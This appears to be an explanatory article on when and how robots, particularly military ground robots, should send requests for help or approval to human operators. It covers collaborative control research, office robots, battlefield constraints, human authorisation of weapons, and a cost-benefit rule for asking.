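# When robots should ask their human operators for help, and how the requests should be designed

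## What a robot's request for help is

A request for help is a message in which a robot asks a person for information, a decision or an action that it needs to continue well. A robot that works out of its operator's sight will sooner or later meet something that its software handles badly, and it can then carry on, stop or ask for help. The request normally goes to the operator, the person responsible for one or more robots while they work, usually from a distance. Engineers have built robots that send such requests since about 2000, mostly for civilian settings. The military has its own reason to be interested. *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), the National Research Council's summary of a workshop that the US Army Research Laboratory supported, briefly explains that human operators have to stay in the control loop because an intelligent adversary makes events hard to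 predict.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose soldiers send a small tracked robot to scout a tunnel. Its operator, who is outside, has given it a route and is checking photographs it took earlier in the tunnel. The robot's range sensors then return conflicting readings about a heap of debris on the floor. The robot stops because the heap may be loose rubble that its tracks can climb or something that will trap it.

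Fong, Thorpe and Baur, in *Robot as Partner*, describe nearly the same situation for an ordinary remotely driven vehicle. With a conventional design, the vehicle can wait for the path to clear, look for a way round, or ignore the conflict and drive on. Waiting can go on indefinitely if debris is blocking the path, a detour can use up time and battery, and driving on can wreck the vehicle. Their own design also lets the vehicle show the operator the sensor data and ask for an opinion.

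In the tunnel, asking for help happens in stages. The robot first has to detect the trouble; if its software mistakes the debris for level floor, it won't ask. It then has to decide whether asking is worth the operator's time, since it might get over the heap unaided. If it asks, it sends a message, such as a camera image with the question of whether it can drive through. Then it waits, because the operator is busy with the photographs and may take a minute to notice the message. If the operator answers "yes", "no" or "keep to the left wall", the robot acts on the answer and resumes scouting. A request is unanswered if the operator doesn't notice it or doesn't reply by a set time. The robot then turns to a fallback its designers chose beforehand, such as backing out to the tunnel mouth or trying the heap at crawling speed. Without a fallback, it will sit in front of the debris until somebody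 answers.

This operator and this robot work under supervisory control, in which the robot acts by itself and the operator sets goals, monitors and steps in. They exchange all information through the human-machine interface, which consists of displays, sounds, controls and speech. Military engineers call the interface device an operator control unit. The versions the Army was developing at the time of the November 2004 workshop included a 17-inch screen, a 12-inch tablet and a handheld computer.

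How well a request works depends a good deal on the operator's workload (the demand that tasks place on limited attention and time) and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next). Someone who has spent ten minutes on photographs knows little about the debris. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control*, point out that an operator with several robots often needs significant time to regain situation awareness after each switch. A request that takes two seconds to answer can therefore take up much more of the operator's time, which matters for how long a robot can go without attention (its neglect time) and how many robots one person can keep working (the fan-out).

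### Approvals, reports and interventions

Robots send operators many messages that are not requests for help. Fong, Thorpe and Baur built a system that used about thirty kinds of message, which they separate by whether the sender expects a response. The sender of a query expects one, though it may come late or never, while an information statement is one-way. For example, a message that the robot has reached the second junction is a status report, which the operator can ignore without leaving the robot stranded.

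An approval request asks permission for an act that the robot could perform but may not perform alone. In combat, the most important such act is firing a weapon. Approval requests can be hard to tell from requests for help. Fong, Thorpe and Baur's *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* lists ten questions that their robot could ask its operator. In one, the robot reports that its motors have stalled and asks the person to come over, which is plainly a request for help. In another, it reports that it has stopped because of collision danger and asks whether to disable the safeguards. The robot is able to disable them itself, but its designers want a person to agree first.

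One test combined a request for help with a request for approval. A robot standing near a door detected movement, sent its operator a picture with a box around the moving area, and asked whether this was an intruder, adding that it would follow him if the answer was yes. A yes, given with a single keypress, both identified the intruder and permitted the robot to follow him. Fong and colleagues suggest that if nobody replied within some period, it might be sensible for the robot to follow the person anyway until the operator told it to stop. That may be acceptable when the robot is only following someone down a corridor, but if it were asking to use a weapon, the same rule would count the operator's silence as consent. A robot that gets no reply to an approval request therefore has to refrain from acting, whereas designers can choose among several reasonable fallbacks for a request for help.

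An intervention is any change an operator makes to what the robot is doing, whether or not the robot asked. Operators often intervene unasked because they see a better route or dislike where the robot is heading. Figures on autonomy usually measure interventions. At the 2004 workshop, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reported on 600 kilometres of runs by experimental unmanned ground vehicles. The vehicles operated autonomously about 88 percent of the time, and human interventions lasted one to three minutes. The National Research Council summary does not separate the interventions that vehicles requested from those that operators chose to make, so the figures roughly show how much human time the vehicles needed, but not how often they would have had to ask for it.

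### From remote control to robots that ask

Teleoperation, the control of a machine from a distance, goes back to the 1940s, when people operated mechanical arms and remote vehicles with simple switches. In its most direct form, the operator steers with hand controllers while watching video. The machine doesn't need to ask for help because the operator already makes every decision. The operator's skill and the radio link limit how well the machine performs.

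Under supervisory control, the operator divides a job into tasks and watches the robot carry out each one alone, instead of steering it. This created a difficulty that direct control did not have. According to Fong and colleagues, a robot in trouble under supervisory control can only continue performing poorly or stop, and the job goes badly if the operator fails to recognise that the robot is unsuited to the situation.

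Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999), in *Collaborative Control*, proposed letting the robot start the conversation by making requests of the human. The system treats the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information", much like its other noisy components. The robot must detect its own limitations, an ability they call self-awareness, adding that they do not mean sentience. It must also keep itself safe without help, because the person may be away or may answer wrongly. Fong's 2001 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University set out the full design.

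The working system that Fong and colleagues describe ran on small wheeled robots with sonar and a camera, and the operator used a pocket computer. Any part of the robot's software could raise a question. A program called the QueryManager stored each question with a priority and an expiry time. When the operator signalled that they were free, it delivered the most urgent question that suited them, based on a profile that scored how accurately they answered and how much they knew. A novice scored 30 on both and an expert 100. The question "Can I drive through?" required 50 on both, so the filter should keep it from a novice, while the request about stalled motors required zero and could go to anyone.

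In an office test, the researchers put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. When its sonar detected an obstacle, the robot stopped, sent a camera image and asked whether it could drive forward. The operator saw that the cat was cardboard and answered yes, and the robot drove on. Other questions required a number, such as the fastest safe speed in a cluttered room, or a judgement on whether an object was a rock worth studying.

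While waiting for an answer, the robot could still try to solve the problem itself. The QueryManager discarded expired questions before the operator saw them, and if no reply came, the robot could raise its own level of autonomy. But *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes a volunteer who grew tired of the questions and ignored them, until the safeguards halted the robot and it would not move without an answer.

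This work was aimed at military reconnaissance, and the US defence research agency DARPA paid for part of it, but the evidence is modest. The driving tests were demonstrations with no comparison system. The user study had eight volunteers, who each spent about an hour with the robot in a cluttered laboratory, and the researchers triggered some of the questions by feeding the robot false sensor data. Fong and colleagues say that their qualitative results cannot guarantee that dialogue always helps, and they propose controlled experiments comparing it with direct control. The tests do show that the mechanism works and that a simple yes can free a stuck robot. However, nobody in the tests was under fire, and the operators had little to distract them apart from driving the robot.

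The next well-known robots to ask for help asked whoever was nearby. The CoBots, developed by Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon, are wheeled robots that navigate office buildings on their own but have no arms. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes an early CoBot that escorted visitors to their meetings. When it lost track of its position, it asked the visitor where it was. It also asked people to open doors and hand it coffee. Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish this from collaborative control because the robot also helps the visitor, by guiding them to the meeting.

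According to the CMU Robotics Institute, the group first released a CoBot to all the residents of one university building on 23 September 2011. The robot's best-known request is for help using the lift. In MIT Technology Review's *Next generation robot needs your help*, it asks its companion to press 7, and then to press the robot's "done" button when they reach that floor. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, describe more steps. The robot asks someone to press the call button, confirm that they have pressed it, and hold the doors. It drives in, asks for its floor, asks someone to hold the doors again, and drives out.

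Their paper is mainly about what the robot should do when nobody is at the lift. The robot first waits there, up to a time limit. Then it chooses which office to disturb by weighing the distance, the chance that the occupant is in and free, and how often and how recently that person has helped. It drives there and asks for help. If the occupant refuses or does not respond, it rules out that office and tries another, giving up when no offices are left.

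A CoBot's situation is easier than that of the robot in the tunnel. A CoBot waiting at a lift loses only time, its helpers are physically present, and if one refuses, it can ask someone else along the corridor. A tunnel has no passers-by whom soldiers would want their robot to ask. But the CoBot's practice of planning for the case in which no help comes also applies in the tunnel.

Newer robots can do some of the things that the CoBots had to ask people to do. Arlt and Asfour, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describe a humanoid, ARMAR-7, that presses the lift button when it can and approaches a person when something prevents it. A CoBot always had to ask for help with the lift, whereas ARMAR-7 has to judge each time whether it needs help, and it can judge wrongly.

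### Asking too often and too seldom

An unnecessary request is one the robot makes when it would have managed alone, or when help could not improve the result. A missed request is one it should have made but did not. Designers can easily reduce either error by accepting more of the other. The early CoBot asked for help whenever its estimated chance of success fell below a threshold. A high threshold makes the robot interrupt people about corridors it could have driven alone, while a low one lets it drive to the wrong place without asking.

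Fong's study provides a clear example of the first error. A safeguard stopped the robot when its battery voltage dropped below a set level, and the robot asked the operator what the level should be. Voltage swings during hard turns, so the robot kept asking the same question. One volunteer told Fong and colleagues that he saw the indicator blinking, assumed it was the same question and ignored it, much as he would junk mail. The next question might have been about something else, so unnecessary requests can lead operators to ignore necessary ones.

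A request can also be necessary for the robot and still waste a particular person's time. A CoBot could not press a lift button, but it could fetch someone from an office when another person was already standing at the lift. In a web survey of fifty people by Rosenthal and Veloso, 69 percent said they would help again within eight hours if they had found nobody else at the lift, compared with 47 percent if they had found someone there. The respondents were imagining a robot, and soldiers cannot decline requests in the same way, though they can ignore them by not looking at the screen.

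Most of this engineering aims to prevent missed requests. IEEE Spectrum's *We Need Robots That Are Smart Enough to Ask for Help* reports on Baxter, a factory robot that University of Maryland researchers taught to rate its confidence in a task and to call a remote person when the rating was low, before it tried and failed. The method depends on an accurate rating, because a robot that is wrongly confident sends no request and leaves no record in its log of the question it should have asked. The operator learns that something went wrong if the robot ends up on its side behind the debris, but probably nobody ever counts the error if it takes a long detour that a one-word answer would have prevented.

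## Should battlefield robots ask their operators for help?

The argument that a battlefield robot should tell its operator when it needs attention has three premises. Combat puts robots into situations their designers did not foresee, and an enemy can create such situations on purpose. People know things about a mission that a robot does not. One operator cannot watch many robots continuously. No single author seems to have made the whole argument. Officers, researchers and journalists have defended the premises, usually while arguing for something else, and the conclusion comes mainly from robotics engineers such as Fong, Thorpe and Baur.

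### Three premises and a conclusion

One problem the US Army still has to solve is what happens when a machine meets circumstances it was not programmed for, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). Robots will probably meet many such circumstances in combat. In Aerotech News' *Like Soldiers, Army robots will one day follow commander intent* (2017), Stuart Young, then a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, said that driverless-car technology was a good starting point but not mature enough for combat. He pointed out that ground robots would have to cross complex terrain where an enemy might deny them GPS.

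The enemy may also put unfamiliar obstacles in a robot's way on purpose. A RAND study, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the United States to plan for sophisticated and adaptive adversaries, and expects militaries to use AI to run elaborate deception campaigns. Unlike a driverless car, which meets strange objects by accident, a military robot may meet a strip of netting because the enemy saw another robot stall at one and hung up more. Young suggested that a robot could learn by deciding how to deal with an unfamiliar obstacle, remembering the outcome and doing better next time. That should work for obstacles that recur, but it does little for the first robot to reach the netting, or if the enemy switches to something else.

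The second premise is that people know context that the robot doesn't. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) gives the example of software that finds a battalion of enemy vehicles in a photograph but doesn't understand why they are there or what their commander has probably told them to do. It concludes that people should remain the dominant partner, but doesn't say that robots should ask them for help. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) comes a little closer to saying so. It holds that people generally do better at tasks that depend on the relationships between things, and advises armed forces to move people to "the boundaries of machine capabilities". A robot reaches such a boundary when it meets something it can't handle.

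These are expert judgements, which Kaushal and colleagues formed partly through three workshops in 2022 and 2023, and AI has improved a good deal since. Ryseff's strongest claim, that no data set will ever fully capture what people know about war, is a prediction and may be wrong. Even if it is, robots would still have reason to ask for help when their operators have information they lack. The operator of the robot in the tunnel may know that another squad walked through an hour ago, or that the commander has called off the search. Better software would not supply either fact if nobody had sent it to the robot. But the operator may know less than the robot about the debris itself, since the robot is in front of it and has range sensors.

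*Minotaurs Not Centaurs* disputes the idea that people should stay in charge. (A centaur has a human head on an animal's body, and a minotaur the reverse.) The paper argues that AI is advancing faster than robotics, so machines can more plausibly replace people in executive roles than in handling objects or moving through clutter. In its view, it will often be right to put soldiers under a machine's direction as fighting speeds up. In the tunnel, the machine would then order a soldier to clear the debris. But the machine would still be getting a person's help, and would need it fairly often if robots are poor at moving through clutter.

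The third premise is that there are too few soldiers to control every robot continuously. Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times. A brigade of several thousand soldiers cannot scale up autonomy if every unmanned vehicle needs a soldier continuously controlling it, according to Military Times, which drew on an analysis by the retired Army leaders Dave Rowland and Brian Hester. Young argued that soldiers in smaller units would be too busy in a future battle to serve as dedicated controllers.

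A recent Army Research Laboratory simulation is at most weak evidence against this premise. Military Times reports that 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating two robotic combat vehicles, a crewed control vehicle, an aircraft and some shared drones against a human-controlled opposing force. The soldiers reported stable workload even as the missions became more complex. This suggests that 13 people can manage such a formation in a simulation, but it is little evidence of how one person would manage ten vehicles.

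These premises alone do not show that the robot should ask, because the operator could, for example, check each robot in turn. With ten robots and a minute for each, though, a robot that gets stuck just after its check will wait nine minutes while the operator looks at the others, which may be doing well. A request can bring the operator sooner, if the robot recognises that it is in trouble.

Senior officers have asked for something close to this. Breaking Defense (2019) quoted Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on its future armoured force, as wanting any information from a machine to come "with a confidence factor". A confidence figure helps operators judge how far to trust a report they are already reading. It doesn't help an operator who is looking at something else, which is the problem requests are meant to solve.

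RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command, examines the difficulties the Army may face in pairing soldiers with AI for particular combat tasks. Its published summary does not mention requests for help. It does say that human-machine teams will probably draw on civilian parallels but need substantial adaptation, and that in the best small units, one soldier can recognise another's silhouette and gait in the dark. This last point suggests one reason a robot might have to ask for help. A soldier who knows a comrade that well can often see that he needs help before he says anything, but nobody has that familiarity with a robot that is out of sight.

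### Soldiers who are too busy to answer

Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control* that soldiers most need a robot's help when they have the least time and attention to spare. An ambush that blocks a robot's path, for example, will probably also force its operator to take cover. An operator who is looking down at a controller has to drop it, grab a weapon and work out what is going on, and may not have those few seconds. The researchers also cite US Marine Corps exercises in which computer displays increased casualties because users were too focused on their screens.

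Their solution is a robot that decides what to do by monitoring the squad. Sensors on the soldiers record their positions, where they point their weapons, how much they have fired and their heartbeats. The software uses these readings to choose one of six behaviours, called plays. If a soldier runs out of ammunition, the robot moves up behind him with more. If a soldier stops firing during a fight and shows signs of stress, the robot moves between him and the enemy. When no other play fits, it follows about five metres behind the machine gunner. Soldiers can override the choice by voice, but they don't have to give the robot orders, and it does not ask for any.

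Dorneich and colleagues tested the robot with a five-person squad that included Iraq war veterans. The squad used airsoft guns to attack a single opponent in an open area of about 75 by 25 metres. In some runs one squad member drove the robot with a joystick, which took up 70 percent of his time. In the others he only monitored it, which took 10 percent on average and less as he got used to it. These figures come from one operator, who raised his hand whenever he was monitoring the robot so that an experimenter could time him. The order of the runs was not strictly balanced, and the people who ran the test had also developed the system.

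This is good evidence against making a soldier steer a robot during an assault, but weaker evidence against letting the robot ask an occasional question, because the test did not include that option. None of the six plays deals with a robot that is stuck, and a robot has few chances to get stuck in an open field. The method also needs a nearby squad for the robot to copy, which a scout robot far ahead of the troops does not have.

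Still, the objection limits what a robot should ask and when. A question about debris can often wait until the shooting stops, if the robot can detect shooting. The sensors and software that Dorneich and colleagues used could already register that soldiers were firing, and a robot could use the same signal to delay any request that isn't urgent. But a robot that would roll into a ravine without an immediate answer probably needs to stop by itself, because its operator may be under fire.

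### Jamming and giving away a position

A robot needs a working radio link or cable to ask for help, and an enemy will try to cut that connection. Homeland Security News Wire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* explains that people still drive most ground robots in Ukraine remotely. Jamming, weather or terrain can interrupt the radio link. Jamming does not affect a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can sever it. Young warned in 2017 that even soldiers may lose contact with their commanders.

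Remote control depends on the communications link far more than requests for help do. Jamming immediately disables a remotely driven robot, whereas a robot that drives itself and asks for help once an hour can carry on until it meets something it can't handle. At that point it is no worse off than a robot that has no way to ask, though it still needs a fallback for when no answer comes.

Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* points out that a robot asking for help must send more than a yes-or-no question, because the operator needs enough information to decide. For lethal weapons, that means at least one clear picture of the target and often video, sent over a network that the enemy is jamming and hacking. The joystick control in Dorneich and colleagues' test used about 484,000 bytes a second on average. At that rate, a compressed photograph of, say, 200,000 bytes would take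 less than half a second to send. A robot that occasionally sends one photograph therefore transmits far less than a robot under constant remote control, though more than one that keeps silent.

Even a brief transmission can be dangerous. The same article notes that an enemy will bomb any transmitter it can trace, and the operator has to transmit too in order to answer. According to Kaushal and colleagues, if a few operators control many machines, the enemy has an incentive to target those operators. Losing an operator could do more harm than losing the robot that asked, because it could disable every robot that depends on that person. Commanders should therefore forbid requests in some places, and robots sent there must be able to carry on or turn back without asking.

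### The time it takes to wait

The best-known military evidence against involving people comes from the Army and DARPA's SESU programme (System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit), which simulated a future company of 200 to 300 soldiers with large numbers of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. An expert on the programme said that people "constantly want to interrupt" the machines. Breaking Defense reported his account from a conference where journalists could not name speakers.

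He argued that a robot that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't, because sending an image of a target and waiting for a person to look at it and press the fire button takes "an eternity at machine speed". According to the article, constantly telling the software what to do also limits it to things that people can think of. Software that practises over thousands or millions of simulated games sometimes finds good tactics that no human player had imagined.

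The account includes no figures for how much time or how many battles were lost because of the interruptions. The simulated world was also far simpler than the real one, and according to the article, AI could not yet manage such operations outside the simulation. A more basic problem is that the soldiers intervened without being asked. They may have interrupted so much because they had no other way to find out whether something was going wrong. An operator who trusts a robot to call when it's in trouble has less reason to keep checking on it, so a good system of requests might even reduce interruptions, though this is a guess and SESU did not report a test of it.

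How much harm a delay does also depends on what the robot would otherwise be doing. In a gunfight, a second may decide who survives. The robot in front of the debris has already stopped, so it loses no time by sending a question while it looks for another way round. But it has to consider where it has stopped, because a minute's wait that may be harmless inside a tunnel gives an enemy time to aim on an exposed hillside.

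### Robots that need too much help

A sceptic could say that a robot that keeps asking for help isn't ready for war, and that engineers should fix the robot instead of designing better questions. DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), which develops self-driving off-road vehicles, also aimed to make robots less dependent on people. Its second phase was to test the software on longer courses while reducing the need for human interventions, according to Shephard's *DARPA RACER robotic vehicle programme approaches its second phase*. Army Technology reported an experiment with more than 55 driverless runs of roughly 4 to 11 miles, at speeds of up to 25 miles an hour. Young, by then RACER's programme manager, said the team had increased its off-road speeds while minimising interaction with the vehicle.

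Fewer interventions are better if the vehicle performs equally well, but whether a robot is worth fielding depends on what it replaces. At the time of the SESU simulations, the robotic combat vehicles in the Army's field experiments each needed two remote operators, a driver and a gunner. A vehicle that needs two minutes of driving help an hour would take up about 3 percent of one person's time, so its need for help is a poor reason to reject it. A vehicle that needs two minutes of help every five minutes would take up 40 percent, and an army might reasonably decide not to field it, particularly if it needed help most often during an assault.

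Judging robots by how seldom people have to step in can also be dangerous. A developer can improve that figure by making the robot more capable or by making it less willing to ask for help. A robot that is merely less willing to ask will look better in a trial on easy ground, but will later drive into the netting without requesting help. A fair comparison has to count damaged vehicles and failed missions as well as interventions, so that failing to ask for needed help lowers the robot's score.

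### Requests that the enemy provokes

If a robot asks for help whenever it sees something strange, an enemy could use mannequins, smoke or scattered scrap to set off a burst of questions just before a real attack, when the operator should be watching for it. A more patient enemy might set up ten harmless decoys in the same doorway, so that the operator answers the eleventh request with "carry on" without looking. Operators can also fall into such habits without an enemy, as the volunteer in Fong's study did after tiring of the battery question.

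The idea that an enemy might deliberately trigger requests for help is an inference from more general warnings. The RAND study on future warfare predicts deception run by AI, and a summary from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls for research into making operators' situation awareness more resilient to enemy attack.

Decoys can also fool a robot that never asks for help. It may stop in front of them or shoot at them, and the operator may not learn why. An operator who suddenly gets six questions about mannequins at least learns that somebody is placing mannequins. The interface could help by grouping similar questions and showing where they came from. A limit on the number of requests would protect the operator's attention more directly, but an enemy who knew the limit could use it up with decoys and leave the robot unable to report a real problem. Designers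 therefore need to reserve some requests for urgent problems, and the robot has to judge urgency without being easy to fool.

### Help with driving and permission to fire

Most of these objections are much stronger for approval requests than for requests for help. The tunnel robot can back out if nobody answers, but a robot without permission to fire must hold its fire, even if the enemy is about to destroy it. It may also have to wait for a person to decide even when it is certain about its target.

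The 2012 text of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* quotes this text and, citing the Congressional Research Service, explains that it refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than real-time control. On that reading, a commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target beforehand, and the 2012 wording would not by itself require a robot to ask before each shot.

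Asking before each shot does not guarantee meaningful human control either. A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies, set five conditions for such control. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. If a robot sends a small picture of a vehicle and allows three seconds for a reply, the operator can press yes or no but will probably lack the time and understanding these conditions require.

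DARPA's trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 shows how the two kinds of request can occur together in practice. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes four driverless ground vehicles from the RACER programme that can hunt targets and coordinate attacks. Three of them carried drones. US European Command requested the trial because it wanted to send robots ahead of its foremost troops, according to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. In January 2026, DARPA's *RACER's finish line* described the programme as near its conclusion.

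The trial started with a simulated tip from satellite imagery, and the operator sent the vehicles to the area. To set a route, an operator only has to mark a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles use their own sensors to examine the terrain. One vehicle went ahead while the others waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away. The last vehicle came forward to assess the field.

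Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that movement and detection were autonomous throughout, but that the robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. OKDiario reports that a person received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen.

A robot that sends its operator a cropped image of a possible target is asking for both help judging whether it is an enemy and approval to attack it. Combining these requests saves time, but an operator who is busy deciding whether to attack may assume the object is an enemy because the software has already labelled it a target. A tight crop can also leave out whatever is beside the object, such as an ambulance. If the robot is unsure what it has seen, it would be safer to ask about that separately, with a wider picture,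 before anyone considers firing.

The trial shows much less about help with movement. Tom's Hardware doesn't report how often the vehicles got into difficulty or people had to step in, and the trial was a demonstration against a simulated enemy, followed by about two dozen military and government visitors. It does show an Army range, a DARPA programme and several commercial systems working together with a person in control of every shot. Military Times describes a similar rule in the Army's Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, where a turret for shooting down drones needed human authorisation.

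In one of its six plays, the squad-following robot of 2010 treated the soldiers' own fire as the decision to shoot. Once they had begun shooting, it fired at the spot where they were aiming, and nobody had to answer a request. This avoids the delay that worried the SESU expert, and a person still chooses the target in some sense. But a soldier who fires one shot at a window has not necessarily decided that a robot should fire at it too. A robot that infers permission from behaviour can be wrong, and unlike a wrong turn in a tunnel, the error may be impossible to undo.

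### One operator and many machines in 2026

Armed forces have needed several people to operate each machine, and they now want one person to control many. *The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025) describes the US Army's vision of one soldier controlling many robots on various missions. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, whose priorities include autonomous combat vehicles, breaching and reconnaissance. The Pentagon also planned a joint demonstration of ground robots, GroundBreaker 1, in North Dakota that month, according to *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026).

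Drones are further along. The Straits Times describes Pasika, a Ukrainian system that lets drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until someone tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when a single operator used a scout drone to find a target and two bomber drones attacked it automatically. The company says it has since tested swarms of up to 25. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme released a video of several drones hitting targets in quick succession. The operator only selects a target, and the software does the rest. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away.

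In these swarms, the drones rarely need to ask for help with flying. The software in the Swarm Forge video comes from the American company Auterion, whose head says that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. This is a practical way to deal with failure when the drones are expendable and each attack is short. A drone has little reason to interrupt its operator about a problem that another drone can solve by taking its place. For swarms of this kind, the trend does weaken the case for requests for help, and it leaves the choice of targets as the operator's main decision.

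Ground vehicles are different because armies often can't abandon them so easily. A robot carrying a wounded soldier can't leave the job to another robot half a mile away, and a vehicle that stops in the only lane through a minefield blocks the vehicles behind it. In both cases somebody has to get that particular machine moving again, but a soldier responsible for ten machines probably won't be watching when it stops.

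Rowland and Hester expect soldiers to progress from operating single systems to supervising several, and eventually to commanding autonomous formations through mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Good human subordinates solve most problems themselves but report when the plan no longer makes sense, and this seems the right model for robots too. A robot should seldom ask how to get past an obstacle, but it should ask sooner when the obstacle prevents it from achieving the commander's goal.

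As each operator takes charge of more ground vehicles, the design of requests matters more. Each robot has to ask less often than it could if it had its own operator, since ten robots that each ask once an hour produce a message every six minutes on average. But each message may be the operator's only sign that something is wrong.

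## How a robot decides whether to ask

A robot should ask for help when the help is worth more than it costs. Help has value only if it raises the robot's chance of success, and it has more value when failure would do more harm. The costs are the interruption to the operator and whatever the robot loses while it waits. The robot should therefore ask if:

(chance of success with help − chance of success alone) × loss from failure > cost of interrupting + cost of waiting

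### The rule with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the robot in the tunnel has a 0.6 chance of getting past the debris alone, and a 0.9 chance if its operator looks at a picture first. Failing to get past would be a loss of 100 units, which could be minutes or money as long as everything is measured in the same unit. Help is then worth (0.9 − 0.6) × 100 = 30. If interrupting the operator is a loss of 10 and waiting is a loss of 5, the total is 15, less than the 30 gained from help, so the robot should ask.

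On an exposed hillside, where an enemy can aim at the robot while it waits, waiting might cost 25 instead of 5. The total is then 35, more than the help is worth, so the robot should carry on. Alternatively, it could drive into cover, where waiting costs less, and ask from there. Waiting also costs more when the operator has many robots, since each request may queue behind others.

The rule assumes the choice is final, but often a robot can try first and ask later. Suppose a failed attempt only means sliding back down the heap, a loss of 10 units. Asking at once means a loss of 15, plus a 0.1 chance of losing 100 despite the help, for an expected loss of 25. If the robot tries alone first, it fails four times in ten, losing 10 and then an expected 25 when it asks. Its expected loss is then 0.4 × 35 = 14, so it should try first.

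If a failed attempt would tip the robot over for good, it can't ask for help afterwards. The average loss from trying alone is then 0.4 × 100 = 40, and the robot should ask before it touches the heap. The chances and the loss are the same as before, but the robot can't make a second attempt. A larger loss can also justify a request when the robot is nearly sure it will succeed. If it is carrying a casualty and a fall would mean a loss of 1,000, raising its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.98 reduces the average loss by 30. That is more than the loss of 15 from asking, so the robot should ask.

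*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works out a similar rule for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one carries a penalty of 11 because the robot must undo it and start over, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The simulated helper names the true cause of the failure 80 percent of the time, gives a useless answer 15 percent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 percent of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking. The robot should therefore ask when p is below about 0.59, the point where the two averages are equal.

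A robot that is right 40 percent of the time has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. For one that is right 80 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks, so it should act. The break-even probability of being right, above which the robot should act, also depends on the penalty for asking a question. It rises to 0.82 if that penalty is 1 and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

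Pathak and Krishna also let the robot consult another of its own sensors before asking a person. When an object slipped out of the gripper, a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) identified the cause from force measurements about 99 percent of the time, while no method that used camera images did better than about 55 percent. A robot that is unsure after looking at an image may therefore benefit more from another sensor than from a person's help. The tunnel robot, for example, might press gently on the debris to see whether it shifts.

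A robot in a tunnel can only estimate these numbers. If it puts its chance of success at 0.8 when the true figure is 0.6, it will value help at only 10 and won't ask. Engineers have tried several ways to estimate the numbers, but most of these methods focus only on the robot's chance of success.

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest way is to measure a sign of trouble and ask for help when it passes a set limit. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule of this kind with a more elaborate method. Under the rule, an exploring robot alerts its operator if it moves less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, or if the area it has explored does not grow for 10 seconds. The second condition detects a robot that keeps moving over ground it has already explored.

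Operators can predict what a threshold will do, and engineers can check it easily. But standing still is only indirect evidence that the robot won't succeed alone, and it doesn't show whether a person could help. A robot that needs 13 seconds to work out a new route will send an unnecessary request. A military robot ordered to keep still behind a wall will do the same, unless its designers switch the rule off in that case. The safeguard that repeatedly triggered the battery question in Fong's study was also a fixed threshold.

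A longer limit reduces these errors but leaves a stuck robot waiting longer. Changing the limit also doesn't help the robot detect problems that have no early symptoms. For example, a robot driving towards a ravine moves well and covers new ground until it falls in.

### Predicting success before starting

A robot can avoid some of these late requests by estimating its chance of success before it acts. RoboSAM, a Maryland factory robot, does this for bin picking, which involves finding one part in a bin of similar parts, lifting it out and setting it down in a particular position. If the part is buried and RoboSAM is unsure it can get it, the robot takes pictures and calls a remote operator, who might tell it to stir the contents and look again (Copeland, 2015, *Robot can assess its situation and call a human for help*).

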